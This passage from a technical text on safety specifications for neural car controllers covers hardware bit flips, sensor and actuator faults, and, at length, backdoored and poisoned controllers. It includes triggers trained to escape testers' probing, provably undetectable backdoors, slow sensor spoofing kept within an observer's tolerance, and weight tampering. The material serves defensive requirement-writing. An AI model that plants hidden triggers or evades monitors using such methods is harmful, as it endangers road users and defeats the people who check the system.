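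| Part | Requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Operating domain | Visibility of at least 150 m, which the car measures ten times a second | Comparison with a calibrated roadside instrument |
| Missed or late detections | At most 1 in 100 entries into fog | 300 entries without a miss |
| False alarms | At most one per 100 hours inside the domain | 300 hours of normal driving without a false alarm |
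| Reaction time | Detection within 1 second and braking command within another 0.2 seconds | Longest times measured on the car's processor under full load |
| Fallback controller | Deceleration of at most 2 m/s² unless radar detects an obstacle, then at least 6 m/s² | Handovers in fog, with and without an obstacle, from the full range of permitted speeds |
| Return to the network | Only after visibility has exceeded 200 m for 10 seconds | Drives through patchy fog |

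## Physical faults in processors, memory, sensors and actuators

Even in clear weather and with a well-tested network, the example car can fail if its hardware breaks or briefly malfunctions. Most such failures come from natural operational faults, which engineers have long known how to count and measure.

### How a bit flips

Cosmic rays and alpha particles can flip a bit in the memory cells that hold a network's weights, according to *An ECC-based Fault Tolerance Approach for DNNs* (2025). *AFarePart* (2025) adds voltage noise and timing violations, in which a circuit's result isn't ready when the next stage reads it. The cell or circuit still works after these faults, but wear can leave a cell permanently stuck at 0 or 1.

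A bit flip in an intermediate value, or activation, usually corrupts one command, because the network recalculates the value in the next control period. A bit flip in a stored weight can affect every command until the weight is rewritten.

The size of the error depends on the number format. A 32-bit floating-point number has a sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 fraction bits. Its value is normally

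±(1 + *f*) × 2^(*E* − 127),

where *f* is the fraction and *E* the number in the exponent bits. For a weight of 0.5, *f* is 0 and *E* is 126, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping the top exponent bit gives 11111110, which is 254, so the weight becomes 2¹²⁷.

| Bit that flips | A weight of 0.5 becomes |
|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.50000006 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |
| Second-highest exponent bit | 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ |
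| Top exponent bit | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |

Flipping the top exponent bit turns a weight of 2 into zero and a weight of 1.5 into NaN (not a number).

An 8-bit integer weight can range from −128 to 127 steps. A single bit flip changes it by at most 128 steps, which happens when the top bit flips. If each step is 1/128, a weight of 0.5 is stored as 64, and flipping its top bit gives −64, or −0.5, which has the wrong sign but an ordinary size.

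### Which bits and layers matter

In a fault-injection study, researchers deliberately flip bits and compare the network's output with a fault-free run. In *TreeFI*, Bires, Traiola and colleagues (2026) flipped single bits in the 32-bit activations of a small image classifier and counted a failure whenever the predicted class changed. Across about 9.4 million injections, the top exponent bit and the first three layers were the most vulnerable. *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (2026) cites earlier work that also found the lower layers of convolutional networks to be more fragile.

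Few developers can run millions of injections for every version of a network. Bires and colleagues therefore group values for which a bit flip has a similar effect, test a sample from each group, and weight the results by how common each group is. This took 34,934 injections and 28 minutes, and the estimates stayed within one percentage point of the full campaign's. That margin is acceptable because the developer multiplies the result by the very small probability that a bit flips.

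Networks with 8-bit weights still have the problem, because the processor adds up the weights' products in larger registers. Jonckers, Vinck and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network*, simulated an 8-bit accelerator register by register, flipping one random bit at a random moment in each run. The 32-bit accumulators, which hold the running sums, were the most vulnerable because they have a wide range and hold their values for a long time.

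| Network and task | Accuracy without faults | Accumulator flips that changed the class, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Three-layer network, handwritten digits | 96.9% | about 25% |
| LeNet, handwritten digits | 98.6% | about 2.5% |
| LeNet, small colour photographs | 70.8% | about 30% |

Bit flips in the 8-bit registers rarely changed the predicted class. Jonckers and colleagues attribute LeNet's lower figure on digits to its greater redundancy, and its higher figure on photographs to its lower accuracy, which leaves less margin for error. Three networks provide little evidence for either explanation, and the task changed along with the accuracy, so the higher figure may be due to the task instead.

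None of these percentages carries over directly to a controller, because a controller's output is the command itself, while a classifier's scores can change without changing the class it chooses. In the digit tests, flips that changed only the scores were nearly as common in LeNet as in the three-layer network. In a controller, each of those flips would have altered the command, though perhaps by too little to matter.

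*CREATE* (Xie, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested a learned controller over whole tasks by simulating calculation errors in an agent that plays the video game Minecraft. A language model plans the agent's work, and the controller, a smaller network trained by reinforcement learning, chooses each action. Both worked well at error rates up to about 10⁻⁷ per bit. Between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻³, the controller tolerated errors much better than the planner. But the agent has hundreds of steps to recover from a wrong action, while a car 100 metres from a lorry has only a few seconds.

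The errors in that study come from lowering the processor's voltage to save energy. A developer who does this knows it will cause more bit flips and accepts them, so the fault is intentional and non-malicious even though each flip is random.

### Protecting memory and calculations

Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits with the data. A common code adds 8 check bits to every 64 bits, corrects any single flipped bit and detects any two. It needs 12.5% more memory, which is less than a kilobyte for the largest of Cao and colleagues' drone and pole-balancing networks. Protecting each 8-bit weight separately would take 5 check bits per weight, or 62.5% more memory.

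Some memory corrects the value it returns without repairing the stored copy. *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+* (Memon, Graczyk and colleagues, 2026) describes a chip with this kind of memory, which repeatedly reported an error at one address. If a second bit in the same word flips, the error-correcting code may be unable to correct the word, so the software should regularly write corrected values back to memory.

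Error-correcting memory does not correct calculation errors, but a range limit can catch the largest of them. The developer records the highest activation in each layer during normal operation, and the program caps anything above it. In a network with 17 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 neurons and four outputs, this adds 128 comparisons to 5,440 multiplications, or about 2% more operations. The check has to accept a value only if it is at or below the limit. A check that looks for values above the limit will let "not a number" through, because comparing it with the limit always returns false. Xie and colleagues used a circuit that detects and clears abnormally large results, but found that smaller errors remained and still harmed the planner.

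The processor can catch smaller errors by running the network twice and comparing the results, with a third run to settle any disagreement. Cao and colleagues' networks use less than 2.6% of the control period, so three runs would take less than 8%. A camera network that uses 60% of the period has no time for a second run. Xie and colleagues raise the same objection to methods that repeat a calculation after detecting an error, since the delay may cause the system to miss a real-time deadline.

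Repeated runs that read the same flipped weight will produce the same wrong command, so each run needs its own copy of the weights. Three runs therefore triple the memory needed for weights. *Efficient Triple Modular Redundancy for Reliability Enhancement of DNNs Using Explainable AI* (2025) proposes storing three copies of only the most critical weights and taking a majority vote.

### Sensor faults and the interval observer

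These protections can't help if a sensor sends a wrong number, because the network then processes bad data correctly. One solution is to calculate the range of readings the sensor could plausibly report. If a car is 40 metres behind another and closing at between 1.9 and 2.1 m/s, the gap a tenth of a second later should be between 39.79 and 39.81 metres, give or take sensor noise and any change of speed. A reading of 41 metres points to a fault.

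*Runtime Monitoring and Fault Detection for Neural Network-Controlled Systems* (Lan, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) develops this idea into a monitor called an *interval observer*. Its example is a cruise controller that follows another car.

1. The observer starts with a range that contains the true position, speed and acceleration of both cars.
2. It converts this into a range of possible network inputs, allowing for sensor noise.
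3. An optimisation program finds the lowest and highest commands that the network could give for any of those inputs.
4. A model of the cars combines these commands with the latest readings and the largest expected disturbance. The result is a range for the cars' next state and for the next readings.
5. The monitor reports a fault if the actual command or the next reading falls outside its range. It also checks whether the whole range of states is safe. If part of the range is unsafe, the car may still be safe, but the monitor cannot confirm it.

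Lan and colleagues tested the monitor only in simulation, on a small network with ten neurons in each hidden layer. When they added an error of up to 0.3 m/s² to the command, the monitor detected it, but a version with a looser calculation in step 3 did not.

They then added an error of up to 5 metres to the other car's reported position and, separately, up to 1 m/s to its reported speed. The check on the measured gap caught both errors. Checking the command alone would have missed them, because the network's command stayed within its range.

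The simulation assumed that sensor noise never exceeded 0.001, which is a millimetre for distance. A real radar is much less precise, and the wider ranges needed to allow for its noise would hide larger faults. A slowly growing error is also harder to catch, because the observer uses the faulty readings to update its estimate. The optimisation took 0.006 seconds on average in each 0.1-second step, but even the longest run must meet the car's deadline.

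### Actuator faults and layer adaptation

If the example car's brakes deliver only half the deceleration the network commands, a command of 6 m/s² produces 3 m/s². The stopping distance from 30 m/s rises from 75 to 150 metres, and the car hits the lorry even though the command was correct.

A controller can compensate for a weakened actuator by sending it larger commands. *Closing the Loop Inside Neural Networks* (Taheri, Chung and Hadaegh, 2025) does this by changing one layer of a network during operation. The simulated spacecraft turns using four reaction wheels, which are motor-driven wheels that rotate the craft when their speed changes. A conventional controller works alongside a six-layer network trained to compensate for weakened wheels.

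Before use, they add small random changes to the weights of one layer at a time and measure how the spacecraft's pointing error changes under faults absent from training. They choose the layer with the most favourable average change, here the fourth. During operation, an adaptation rule continuously adjusts only that layer's weights to reduce the error.

In the test, one wheel lost 50% of its effectiveness for 15 seconds and another lost 75% for 30 seconds. Adapting the fourth layer gave a smaller error than adapting the first, the fifth or none. Taheri and colleagues also prove that the error shrinks exponentially until it is within a fixed bound. The proof assumes that disturbances are limited, that every wheel keeps some effectiveness, and that the chosen layer has some set of weights that would nearly cancel the fault. It doesn't guarantee that the bound is small enough for a particular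 mission.

The conventional controller performed better with a separate module's estimate of the damage when that module estimated the 50% loss at 40%, but worse when it estimated the 75% loss at 45%. A requirement for such a module should therefore limit its error.

Adaptation also changes the weights after acceptance, so it needs the same external limit as online learning. It cannot restore lost braking force either. If weakened brakes can deliver at most 4 m/s², the car cannot stop from 30 m/s within 100 metres. The specification should require the car to compare commanded with measured deceleration and reduce its top speed when the measured value falls short, in this case to about 27 m/s.

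### Rates that engineers can measure

Hardware engineers can list possible faults, whereas data engineers cannot list missing recordings. In *New categories of Safe Faults in a processor-based Embedded System*, Gursoy, Jenihhin and colleagues (2019) counted 115,137 possible faults in a small processor, each a signal stuck at 0 or 1. They found that 5,434 of these (4.72%) could not cause a failure in their system, for example because they affected instructions the program never used. For each remaining fault, an engineer estimates how often it occurs and how likely it is to cause a failure, then combines the two estimates.

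For a small network with 60,000 bits of weights, suppose each bit flips at a rate of 10⁻¹² per hour and 5% of flips lead to a dangerous command. The rate of dangerous flips is

60,000 × 10⁻¹² × 0.05 = 3 × 10⁻⁹ per hour.

ISO 26262's most demanding level sets a target of less than 10⁻⁸ per hour for random hardware failures that violate a safety goal. The small network would use about a third of that allowance. A camera network with 80 million bits would exceed it by a factor of 400 at the same rates, so it would need error-correcting memory.

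Engineers can also speed up the test with a particle beam, but no similar machine can produce billions of hours of unusual traffic. Memon and colleagues placed a board running an image classifier in a proton beam of about 10⁷ particles per square centimetre per second. If ordinary use exposed the board to ten equally harmful particles per square centimetre per hour, one second in the beam would equal a million hours of use. Their 65 minutes of monitored operation would then equal about 4 billion hours, more than the 3 billion failure-free hours needed to support a claim of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour.

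During the test, seven interruptions stopped the program on the board, and two other events produced wrong classes while the program kept running. With so few events, the estimates are rough, so the 95% interval for wrong-output events under the wider of two beams spans a factor of about 30. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026) also points out that results from one kind of chip may not apply to another. Simulation is cheaper, but *Shooting Neutrons at Neurons* (2026) notes that some simulated error models have never been validated against real data.

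### Masked faults and plausible commands

The share of flips that cause a dangerous command is much harder to establish than the flip rate. Rounding can discard an error, and a ReLU turns any negative value into zero, whether or not it is correct. This masking makes many flips harmless, but a flipped weight may have no effect during hours of ordinary driving and cause a dangerous command only when a lorry appears. A developer who tests injected flips only on recordings of clear roads will therefore underestimate the share. Like the network's own failure rate, the 5% in the calculation above is valid only for a particular mix of conditions.

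Other faults produce a wrong command that looks normal. Suppose the network computes a braking command of 6 m/s² by adding several terms, one of which is a neuron's output of 3 multiplied by a weight of 0.5. If a fault flips the weight's sign, that term falls from 1.5 to −1.5 and the command falls to 3 m/s². No range limit would reject this command, but the car would now need 150 metres to stop.

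Memon and colleagues recorded a real example in which their classifier labelled the first 61 images in a block of 100 correctly and the next 39 all as "bird", although none of the test images contained a bird. The program kept producing answers at the usual intervals. The system log contained no related error, the memory test had passed before the block began, and the power readings were normal. The wrong answers continued until a scheduled reload ended the block. In the example car, 39 identical commands would last 3.9 seconds, during which the car could travel 117 metres.

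Checking that the program is still running is therefore not enough, and Memon and colleagues recommend checking the content of the output from end to end. The car could do this once a second by giving the network a stored input and comparing the command with the known answer. At ten commands a second, this adds 10% to the computing time. The test could take up to a second to detect a fault, and it would miss a bit flip that doesn't affect the command for the stored input, so the car still needs the radar check.

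In the acceptance test, the developer shall inject bit flips into weights, activations and accumulators while the network drives a simulated car through the full mix of conditions in its operating domain. Testers shall count violations of the braking and clear-lane rules, not changes in the network's output.

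## Intentional faults in training and in use

Although only 5% of random bit flips in a network's weights are dangerous, an attacker who can flip one bit will choose a dangerous one. Attackers also choose when to cause a fault, and they can cause two faults together that would almost never coincide by chance.

Avizienis and colleagues divide malicious faults into *malicious logic*, such as a trapdoor that a developer builds into a program, and *intrusion attempts*, in which someone acts on the system from outside during use. A hidden trigger in a network's weights is malicious logic, and a false radar echo is an intrusion attempt.

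### Who can tamper with training

Several outside parties usually contribute to a neural controller. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, note that an outside firm is credited with labeling two well-known driving datasets. According to *PNAct* (2025), a developer may also outsource the training or download a finished network. Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Fox in the Henhouse*, cite security audits that found exploitable vulnerabilities in more than 40% of externally sourced models, though a vulnerability may be accidental.

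Liu and colleagues demonstrated an attack through a less obvious supplier, the provider of ready-made policies that some developers use to control the other participants in a training simulation. The malicious policy made only moves that the rules allowed and never tampered with the learner's data, reward or weights. When the learner responded to the trigger in the way the attacker wanted, the policy played badly, which reinforced that response. With triggers in only 3% of the training data, the attack's success rate peaked above 90%, and the learner's score fell by about 80%. A car maker that trains in simulation should therefore check who supplied the policies that control its simulated traffic.

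Spot checks catch some tampering. If a labelling firm has altered 3% of the recordings, a second firm that relabels 100 of them at random has a 95% chance of including at least one altered recording. If the labelling firm altered only one in 10,000, the second firm would have to relabel about 30,000 for the same chance. The check also works only where the altered command looks wrong, as a sudden left turn on an empty road does. In Liu and colleagues' attack, every move was legitimate.

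### Why a hidden trigger passes the acceptance test

A network with a hidden trigger can pass testing because the attacker chooses a trigger that rarely appears by chance. Suppose it occurs naturally in one encounter in a billion. The chance of it appearing in the example car's 30,000 test encounters is about 0.003%, and it adds only 10⁻⁹ to the failure probability per encounter, so the car passes. On the road, the attacker can make the trigger appear at will. The factor *w*, by which a condition becomes more common in use than in testing, can then reach a billion, and the bound F_use ≤ *w* × F_test no longer limits F_use.

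*Stop-and-Go* (Wang, Sarkar and colleagues, 2020) is an early demonstration of a backdoor in the controller of a simulated car that adjusts its speed to smooth out traffic jams. The trigger was a combination of the speeds and positions of nearby cars, which a malicious driver could partly bring about. In normal traffic, the controller's reward fell by at most 1%. With the trigger present, the controller could cause a jam or make the car hit the one in front.

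Chen and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training data of a simulated driving agent. The trigger was a manoeuvre by two other cars, such as both passing the agent at the same moment. They measured how often the agent failed to reach its destination. Each range below covers three trigger patterns, with 100 runs for each.

| Task | Clean agent | Poisoned agent, no trigger | Poisoned agent, with trigger |
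|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0% | 0% | 90–100% |
| Medium | 23% | 15–34% | 73–100% |
| Hard | 18% | 21–33% | 56–100% |

On the hard task, the poisoned agents did somewhat worse even without the trigger, but a customer who receives a single agent has no clean one to compare it with. The trigger sometimes had less effect on agents trained by imitation, like the example car's network. On the hard task, these agents failed in 35% of runs without the trigger and 31% with it, but on the easy task the trigger raised their failure rate from 33% to 90%.

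Chen and colleagues anticipated that testers might look for a trigger by trying similar manoeuvres, so they also trained the agents to behave correctly in situations that resemble it. On the medium and hard tasks, this cut the failures that near-misses caused from 78–100% to 9–13%, so a tester who came close to the trigger would probably notice little.

Triggers also work on real robots. In *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026) poisoned the training of a small wheeled robot that navigates by camera and laser rangefinder (LiDAR). The trigger was a printed patch on the floor. The clean robot reached its goal in 91.1% of trials and the poisoned one in 89.1%. The patch produced the attacker's chosen behaviour in 83.5% of trials. Distinguishing the two robots' success rates with 95% confidence would take roughly 1,700 trials of each.

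Three older attacks, developed mainly in simulation, succeeded in only 21% to 57% of trials on the same robot. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the LiDAR readings, which varied between runs and were outside the attacker's control. But genuine LiDAR readings did not stop the stronger attack, because the same network processed data from both sensors. The example car's radar check is more likely to stop such an attack because it can override the network from outside.

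### Triggers that no feasible test can find

All these triggers might have been found by someone with a better detector.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a malicious trainer can hide a trigger so well that no feasible computation reveals it. The paper gives two kinds of construction, which rest on different assumptions.

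One kind of backdoor uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The trainer adds a part to a finished classifier. This part checks each input for a valid signature and overrides the output if it finds one. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find a single input on which the altered classifier gives a different output from the original, even after reading its weights. The proof of this assumes, as much of cryptography does, that some functions are easy to calculate but infeasible to reverse. If one input in 2¹²⁸ carried a valid signature by chance, 30,000 random tests would have a probability of about 10⁻³⁴ of finding one. An examiner who reads the weights might still notice the added part.

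The other kind withstands even that examination. The trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers that set the network's first layer. Let *D* be any efficient test that accepts or rejects a network. Then

|P(*D* accepts an honest network) − P(*D* accepts an altered network)|

is too small to matter. A test that did better would also solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe to be infeasible.

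This stronger proof covers only certain classifiers with one hidden layer, whose first-layer weights keep their initial random values. Ordinary training changes every layer, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether such a trigger would survive ordinary training. They did not study controllers, but the signature construction applies to any classifier, and a component that overrides a classifier's output could presumably override a braking command.

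An assessor's acceptance test is one example of *D*. "The network shall contain no hidden trigger" is therefore a poor requirement if the only evidence comes from tests on the finished network. Requiring a proof of robustness doesn't solve this problem. A trainer can produce a network that looks the same as a robust one but gives a wrong output after a small, secret change to any input. No efficient method can then certify the robust network, because certifying it would distinguish it from the other.

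The developer has to control the training instead. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer supply the random numbers, or that several servers generate them jointly so that one honest server is enough. The trainer would then prove mathematically that it had followed the agreed algorithm, which would take much more computation than the training itself. This doesn't help a customer who also relies on the supplier to design the training. The customer also can't count on further training to remove a trigger, because Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a trainer can rewrite any network so that gradient descent, the usual training method, leaves it unchanged.

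A cheaper requirement for the example car is that the manufacturer shall choose the random seed, keep a cryptographic fingerprint of the data and repeat the contractor's training run. The weights from the two runs shall match exactly. Both runs need the same hardware and software, because even adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result.

### Triggers that a defender can reconstruct or block

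An attacker who controls only the labels has less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that any trigger such an attacker installs can feasibly be reconstructed. If the network can learn a trigger from labelled examples, a defender with equally many examples can learn it by running the same training. The proof requires that the training examples come from the same distribution as the inputs in use, and that the defender has full access to the network.

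It also assumes that the defender has examples with and without the trigger. Kaneko does not show how to get these examples or how to detect that a network has a trigger. The experiments used language models. For a car, the examples would probably come from incidents, so the car should store its sensor readings for the 30 seconds before any collision or any command that the radar check overrides.

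Defenders can sometimes remove a trigger without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a program that adds two numbers but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To add *x* and *y*, the user picks a random number *u*, has the program calculate *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, then has it add the results. All three steps are correct together at least 55% of the time, so a majority vote over many values of *u* is almost always right. An attacker who corrupts one particular sum gains little, because the program rarely receives that sum.

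The proofs for learned models in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* require the correct outputs to follow a simple pattern, such as one close to a linear or polynomial function. A rule that derives braking from distance and speed might qualify, but a developer who knew that rule would have little need for a network. The paper has no comparable proof for driving from camera images.

A runtime monitor can look for the effects of a trigger. *BehaviorGuard* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) measures how far a controller's action probabilities differ from those in clean runs. If five steps in a row look abnormal, the monitor starts replacing the controller's actions with ones that were usual at that point in clean runs. In the video game Breakout, a trigger cut the average score from 445 to 33, and the monitor raised it to 518.

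At ten commands a second, five steps take half a second. A car at 30 m/s travels 15 metres in that time, which would reduce the example car's 19-metre margin to 4 metres. By default, the monitor also replaces only half of the abnormal actions, which may be enough in a game but not when a car has to brake for a lorry. Yu and colleagues have not yet tested the monitor against attackers who try to evade it, and they expect it to need recalibration when conditions change.

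Defences during training gave mixed results against the two-car trigger. Smoothing the recorded paths of other cars cut triggered failures from 100% to between 21% and 31% when the attacker wanted sudden braking. When the attacker wanted a left turn, the agent still failed every time.

### Robustness to a bounded input change

An attacker who had no part in the training can still alter what the controller receives. *Robustness* limits the effect of such changes. A controller *M* is robust at an input *x* if

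‖*x*′ − *x*‖ ≤ ε ⇒ |*M*(*x*′) − *M*(*x*)| ≤ δ for every *x*′.

The expression ‖*x*′ − *x*‖ is the size of the change, measured for instance as the largest change in any pixel. No change of size up to ε may alter the command by more than δ. A *certificate* is a formal proof of this for a given *x*, ε and δ, so it also covers changes that no attacker has thought of yet.

A robustness certificate does not cover changes larger than ε. A sticker changes a few pixels completely, so a certificate for small changes to all pixels doesn't apply to it. A robust command can also be wrong. If the network fails to brake for a lorry, the certificate may prove only that it will still fail when the image changes slightly. For the example car, the certificate should therefore prove that the braking command stays at or above 6 m/s² for every permitted change.

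One way to obtain robustness is to feed the network many copies of the input, each with different random noise, and average the commands. Consider a controller that receives one distance reading and adds noise of up to σ metres either way. If an attacker shifts the reading by *n* metres, the old and new ranges differ by *n* metres at each end. For commands between 0 and *R*, the average therefore changes by at most

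*R* × *n*/(2σ).

With *R* = 6 m/s², σ = 10 metres and *n* = 1 metre, this is 0.3 m/s².

The averaging can weaken braking at the threshold. Suppose the original controller brakes at 6 m/s² whenever the reading is 100 metres or less, and otherwise not at all. At exactly 100 metres, half of the noisy readings are above the threshold, so the average is only 3 m/s² and the car no longer meets its guarantee. The developer would have to move the threshold to 110 metres, which would make the car start braking for vehicles up to 120 metres away.

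Goldwasser and colleagues analyse this kind of averaging as a defence against triggers and stress that it works only against changes no larger than the chosen amount of noise. An attacker who knows that amount can use a larger change. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* calls the method ineffective against malicious trainers, who can corrupt every input near the one they want to attack.

### From one command to a whole drive

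Even if every command satisfies its certificate, the car can crash. Suppose that no permitted input change can alter the command by more than 0.2 m/s². In slow traffic, the car follows another at the same speed, 10 metres behind, and the attacker always pushes the command towards less braking. If nothing corrects for this, after 10 seconds the car is 2 m/s too fast and has gained

½ × 0.2 × 10² = 10 metres,

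so it hits the car in front.

A good controller would brake as the gap shrank, but a certificate for single steps does not establish that this controller will. Whether it does depends on how the car moves and how strongly the controller corrects errors. The attack may also take the car into situations that no certificate covers. If a verifier could certify 95% of images and successive images were independent, the chance of certifying all 20 images in a two-second stretch would be 36%.

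A safety proof for the whole drive has to account for an attacker. Clavière and colleagues calculated the reachable states for two aircraft without an attacker, and their calculation could be extended to include one. At every step, the verifier would widen the network's input range by ε and follow every command that could result. The larger ranges would grow with each step, so the proof would succeed for fewer starting states. The result would also depend on ε, which the developer would have to justify from what an attacker can physically do to the sensor.

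### False sensor signals and tampered memory

An attacker who transmits a false radar echo or satellite signal can make large changes to the measurements. The interval observer described earlier works well against sudden jumps because it rejects readings that the car's motion cannot explain, but an attacker who knows its limits can stay within them. If the observer tolerates an unexplained change of 0.1 metres per reading, at ten readings a second, the attacker can shift the measured gap by 20 metres in 20 seconds, which is more than the example car's whole margin.

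The car can detect this if it also measures the gap by other physical means. A requirement might be that when camera and radar distances differ by more than 5 metres for 0.3 seconds, the car shall hand over to the fallback controller and use the shorter distance. The comparison must run outside the network. The developer should also test what happens when an attacker triggers the handover, because the check creates a new weakness if a false echo can make the car slow abruptly.

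Error-correcting codes detect accidental bit flips, but an attacker who can write to memory can defeat them by storing new weights with matching check bits. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (2025) considers an attacker who plants a trigger in the weights after clean training, so checks on the data and the training run would not reveal it.

A digital signature on the weights protects against tampering, provided the attacker doesn't have the manufacturer's key. The car shall check the signature whenever it starts and repeat the check while driving. For a 10-megabyte network (80 million bits), a processor that can check 100 megabytes a second needs a tenth of a second of processing time, which it can spread over many control periods. The signature proves only that the manufacturer approved these weights, so checking it won't detect a trigger that a supplier planted before approval.

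### Naming the attacker instead of a rate

Engineers can measure how often cosmic rays flip a bit, but attacks have no such natural rate, because they depend on what people want and know. The number of attacks on a car may be zero for five years and rise to thousands in the week after someone publishes a method.

Attacks also invalidate the calculation that multiplied the network's failure rate by the radar's, because an attacker can wait until both fail or can cause both to fail. Identical weights in every car make this worse, since one trigger works on the whole fleet.

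The specification can instead describe what the attacker is able to do. Liu and colleagues compare attacks according to whether the attacker can read or alter the victim's observations, rewards and policy, during training and in use. A requirement needs this kind of detail about *access*, together with the attacker's *knowledge* and *resources*. If *K* is the set of all attacks that these permit, the probabilistic contract becomes

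P(G | A, *a*) ≥ AC for every attack *a* in *K*.

The remaining probability comes from traffic, weather and sensor noise, not from the attacker, because the guarantee has to hold for the worst attack in the set.

The following attackers are illustrations for the example car.

| Attacker | Access | Knowledge | Resources | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person at the roadside | Can place printed objects near the road | Car model and network design | One week and €1,000 | Braking guarantee still holds |
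| Other drivers | Control two nearby cars | Any hidden trigger | Ordinary cars | Radar check still prevents a collision |
| Labelling firm | Can alter 5% of recordings | The labelling instructions | Its own staff | Spot checks find altered labels, or the trained network still meets its guarantees |
| Workshop employee | One hour with the car | The file format of the weights | Standard workshop tools, no signing key | Car refuses altered weights |

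The safest assumption is one that cryptographers have long used, that an attacker knows everything except the secret keys. *Security for Machine Learning-based Software Systems* (Chen and Babar, 2022) cites work on Android apps that use the same machine-learning toolkit. More than 87% of the apps were structurally similar to each other, and attacks succeeded on all ten chosen as representative. A car maker that starts from a publicly available neural network faces the same problem.

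For small input changes, a proof can show that the car meets the requirement. For most other attacks, independent testers have to attack the car with exactly the access and resources specified in the requirement. If any attack succeeds, the car doesn't meet the requirement. If none does, the evidence is still weaker than 30,000 test encounters without a failure, because the testers' attempts are not a random sample of future attacks and so the 3/*n* rule doesn't apply.

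Some attacks are more likely than others, and engineers can grade them as cybersecurity standards already do, by such things as the time, skill and equipment they take. A trigger that requires control of a supplier and two accomplices in cars is harder to use than a printed sticker. Motives also differ. Wang and colleagues call their crash an "insurance attack", which suggests a profit that a traffic jam would not bring.

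Grades like these help a developer decide which attackers to put in the table and which to deal with first. They are only rankings, so a "low" cannot be multiplied by a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. A grade can also become outdated suddenly if someone leaks a key. The specification should therefore record why the developer judged each excluded attack too difficult, and the manufacturer should review those reasons whenever researchers publish a new attack on a similar controller.

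### Knowing trade-offs and operator misuse

People also cause faults on purpose without meaning harm. According to Avizienis and colleagues, such faults during development generally come from trade-offs made to keep performance acceptable, make the system easier to use or save money. During use, an operator may break a procedure without realising the danger, or improvise in a situation that nobody foresaw.

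Suppose the example car's network is too slow for its processor, and the team removes a third of its neurons. The overall failure rate rises from 0.8 to 0.9 per 10,000 encounters, still within the limit. But if all the extra failures happen at dusk, when 1% of encounters occur, the failure rate at dusk rises by 10 per 10,000. The team knew the smaller network would do worse in some conditions but chose not to check which ones.

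Such decisions arguably need no separate technical requirements. A required minimum number of drives in rain, for example, covers both recordings lost by accident and rain trials skipped on purpose. Requiring testers to report failures separately for each condition would likewise reveal the problem at dusk, whatever its cause.

A team that chose to skip its rain trials knows about the gap and can record it, whereas lost recordings may go unnoticed until a check finds them. The team may also be tempted to waive the check that would expose the gap. One procedural requirement addresses this: for every known departure from the data, test or design plan, the team shall record the reason, the conditions affected and an expiry date, and someone who is not responsible for the delivery schedule shall approve the departure. If the missing evidence is about rain, rain shall stay outside the operating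 domain until the team has supplied that evidence.

Operator misuse needs technical requirements, because no check on the training can prevent it. If the driver raises the set speed from 30 to 35 m/s, the car needs 102 metres to stop when braking at 6 m/s², so it cannot stop in time for a lorry 100 metres away. The safety contract is not violated, because it assumes a speed of at most 30 m/s, but it does not protect the driver at 35 m/s. The car shall therefore refuse a set speed above 30 m/s while the network is in control.

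A limit that nobody can override may be dangerous too, because a driver may have to accelerate to avoid a lorry approaching from behind. The accelerator and brake pedals should always work, but pressing the accelerator beyond the limit should end the network's control and give a clear warning. Testers can check this with drivers who have not read the manual.

### One attack in two phases

A hidden trigger belongs in both the development and operation columns of the earlier fault table, because the behaviour is planted during development and triggered in use. The planted behaviour is a vulnerability as Avizienis and colleagues define the term, and they expressly allow a vulnerability to be malicious. By contrast, if someone alters the weights in a finished car, both parts of the attack happen in use.

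Some triggers may escape every test, so supplier controls must be backed up by protection on the road. Supplier controls are still necessary, because the radar check can prevent a collision with a lorry but not a sudden turn into a ditch.

| Phase | Requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Manufacturer chooses the random seed and repeats the training run | Identical weights from both runs |
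| Development | No data, starting weights or simulated traffic of unknown origin | Signed record for each item |
| Use | Separate limits on braking, acceleration and steering hold whatever the network commands | Tests in which a substitute network issues the worst possible commands |
| Use | Car stores sensor readings around every override | Inspection of stored readings after staged overrides |
| Use | Manufacturer can withdraw a network from all cars within 24 hours | Timed exercise on part of the fleet |

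The test with a substitute network is especially useful because the developer doesn't have to guess the trigger. It shows how much harm the car could do if an attacker completely controlled the network's output. The developer can run the same test for accidental faults, where the worst command may be rare enough to tolerate, but has to assume that an attacker will cause that command at the worst moment.

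## A worked specification for a neural cruise controller

An adaptive cruise controller keeps a car at the driver's chosen speed and slows it when the car ahead is too close. It suits a complete specification because researchers who build verification tools use one as a shared test problem, and its equations, network size and safety rule are published. The specification below adds invented details to that problem, and any figure without a named source is illustrative.

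### The controller and its hazards

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the shared problem. A network with five layers of 20 neurons receives the set speed, the desired time gap, the car's own speed, the distance to the car ahead and the difference between the two cars' speeds. It outputs an acceleration command ten times a second. In the car specified here, a lidar measures the distance and the network can brake at up to 6 m/s². A separate emergency brake with its own camera can override the network.

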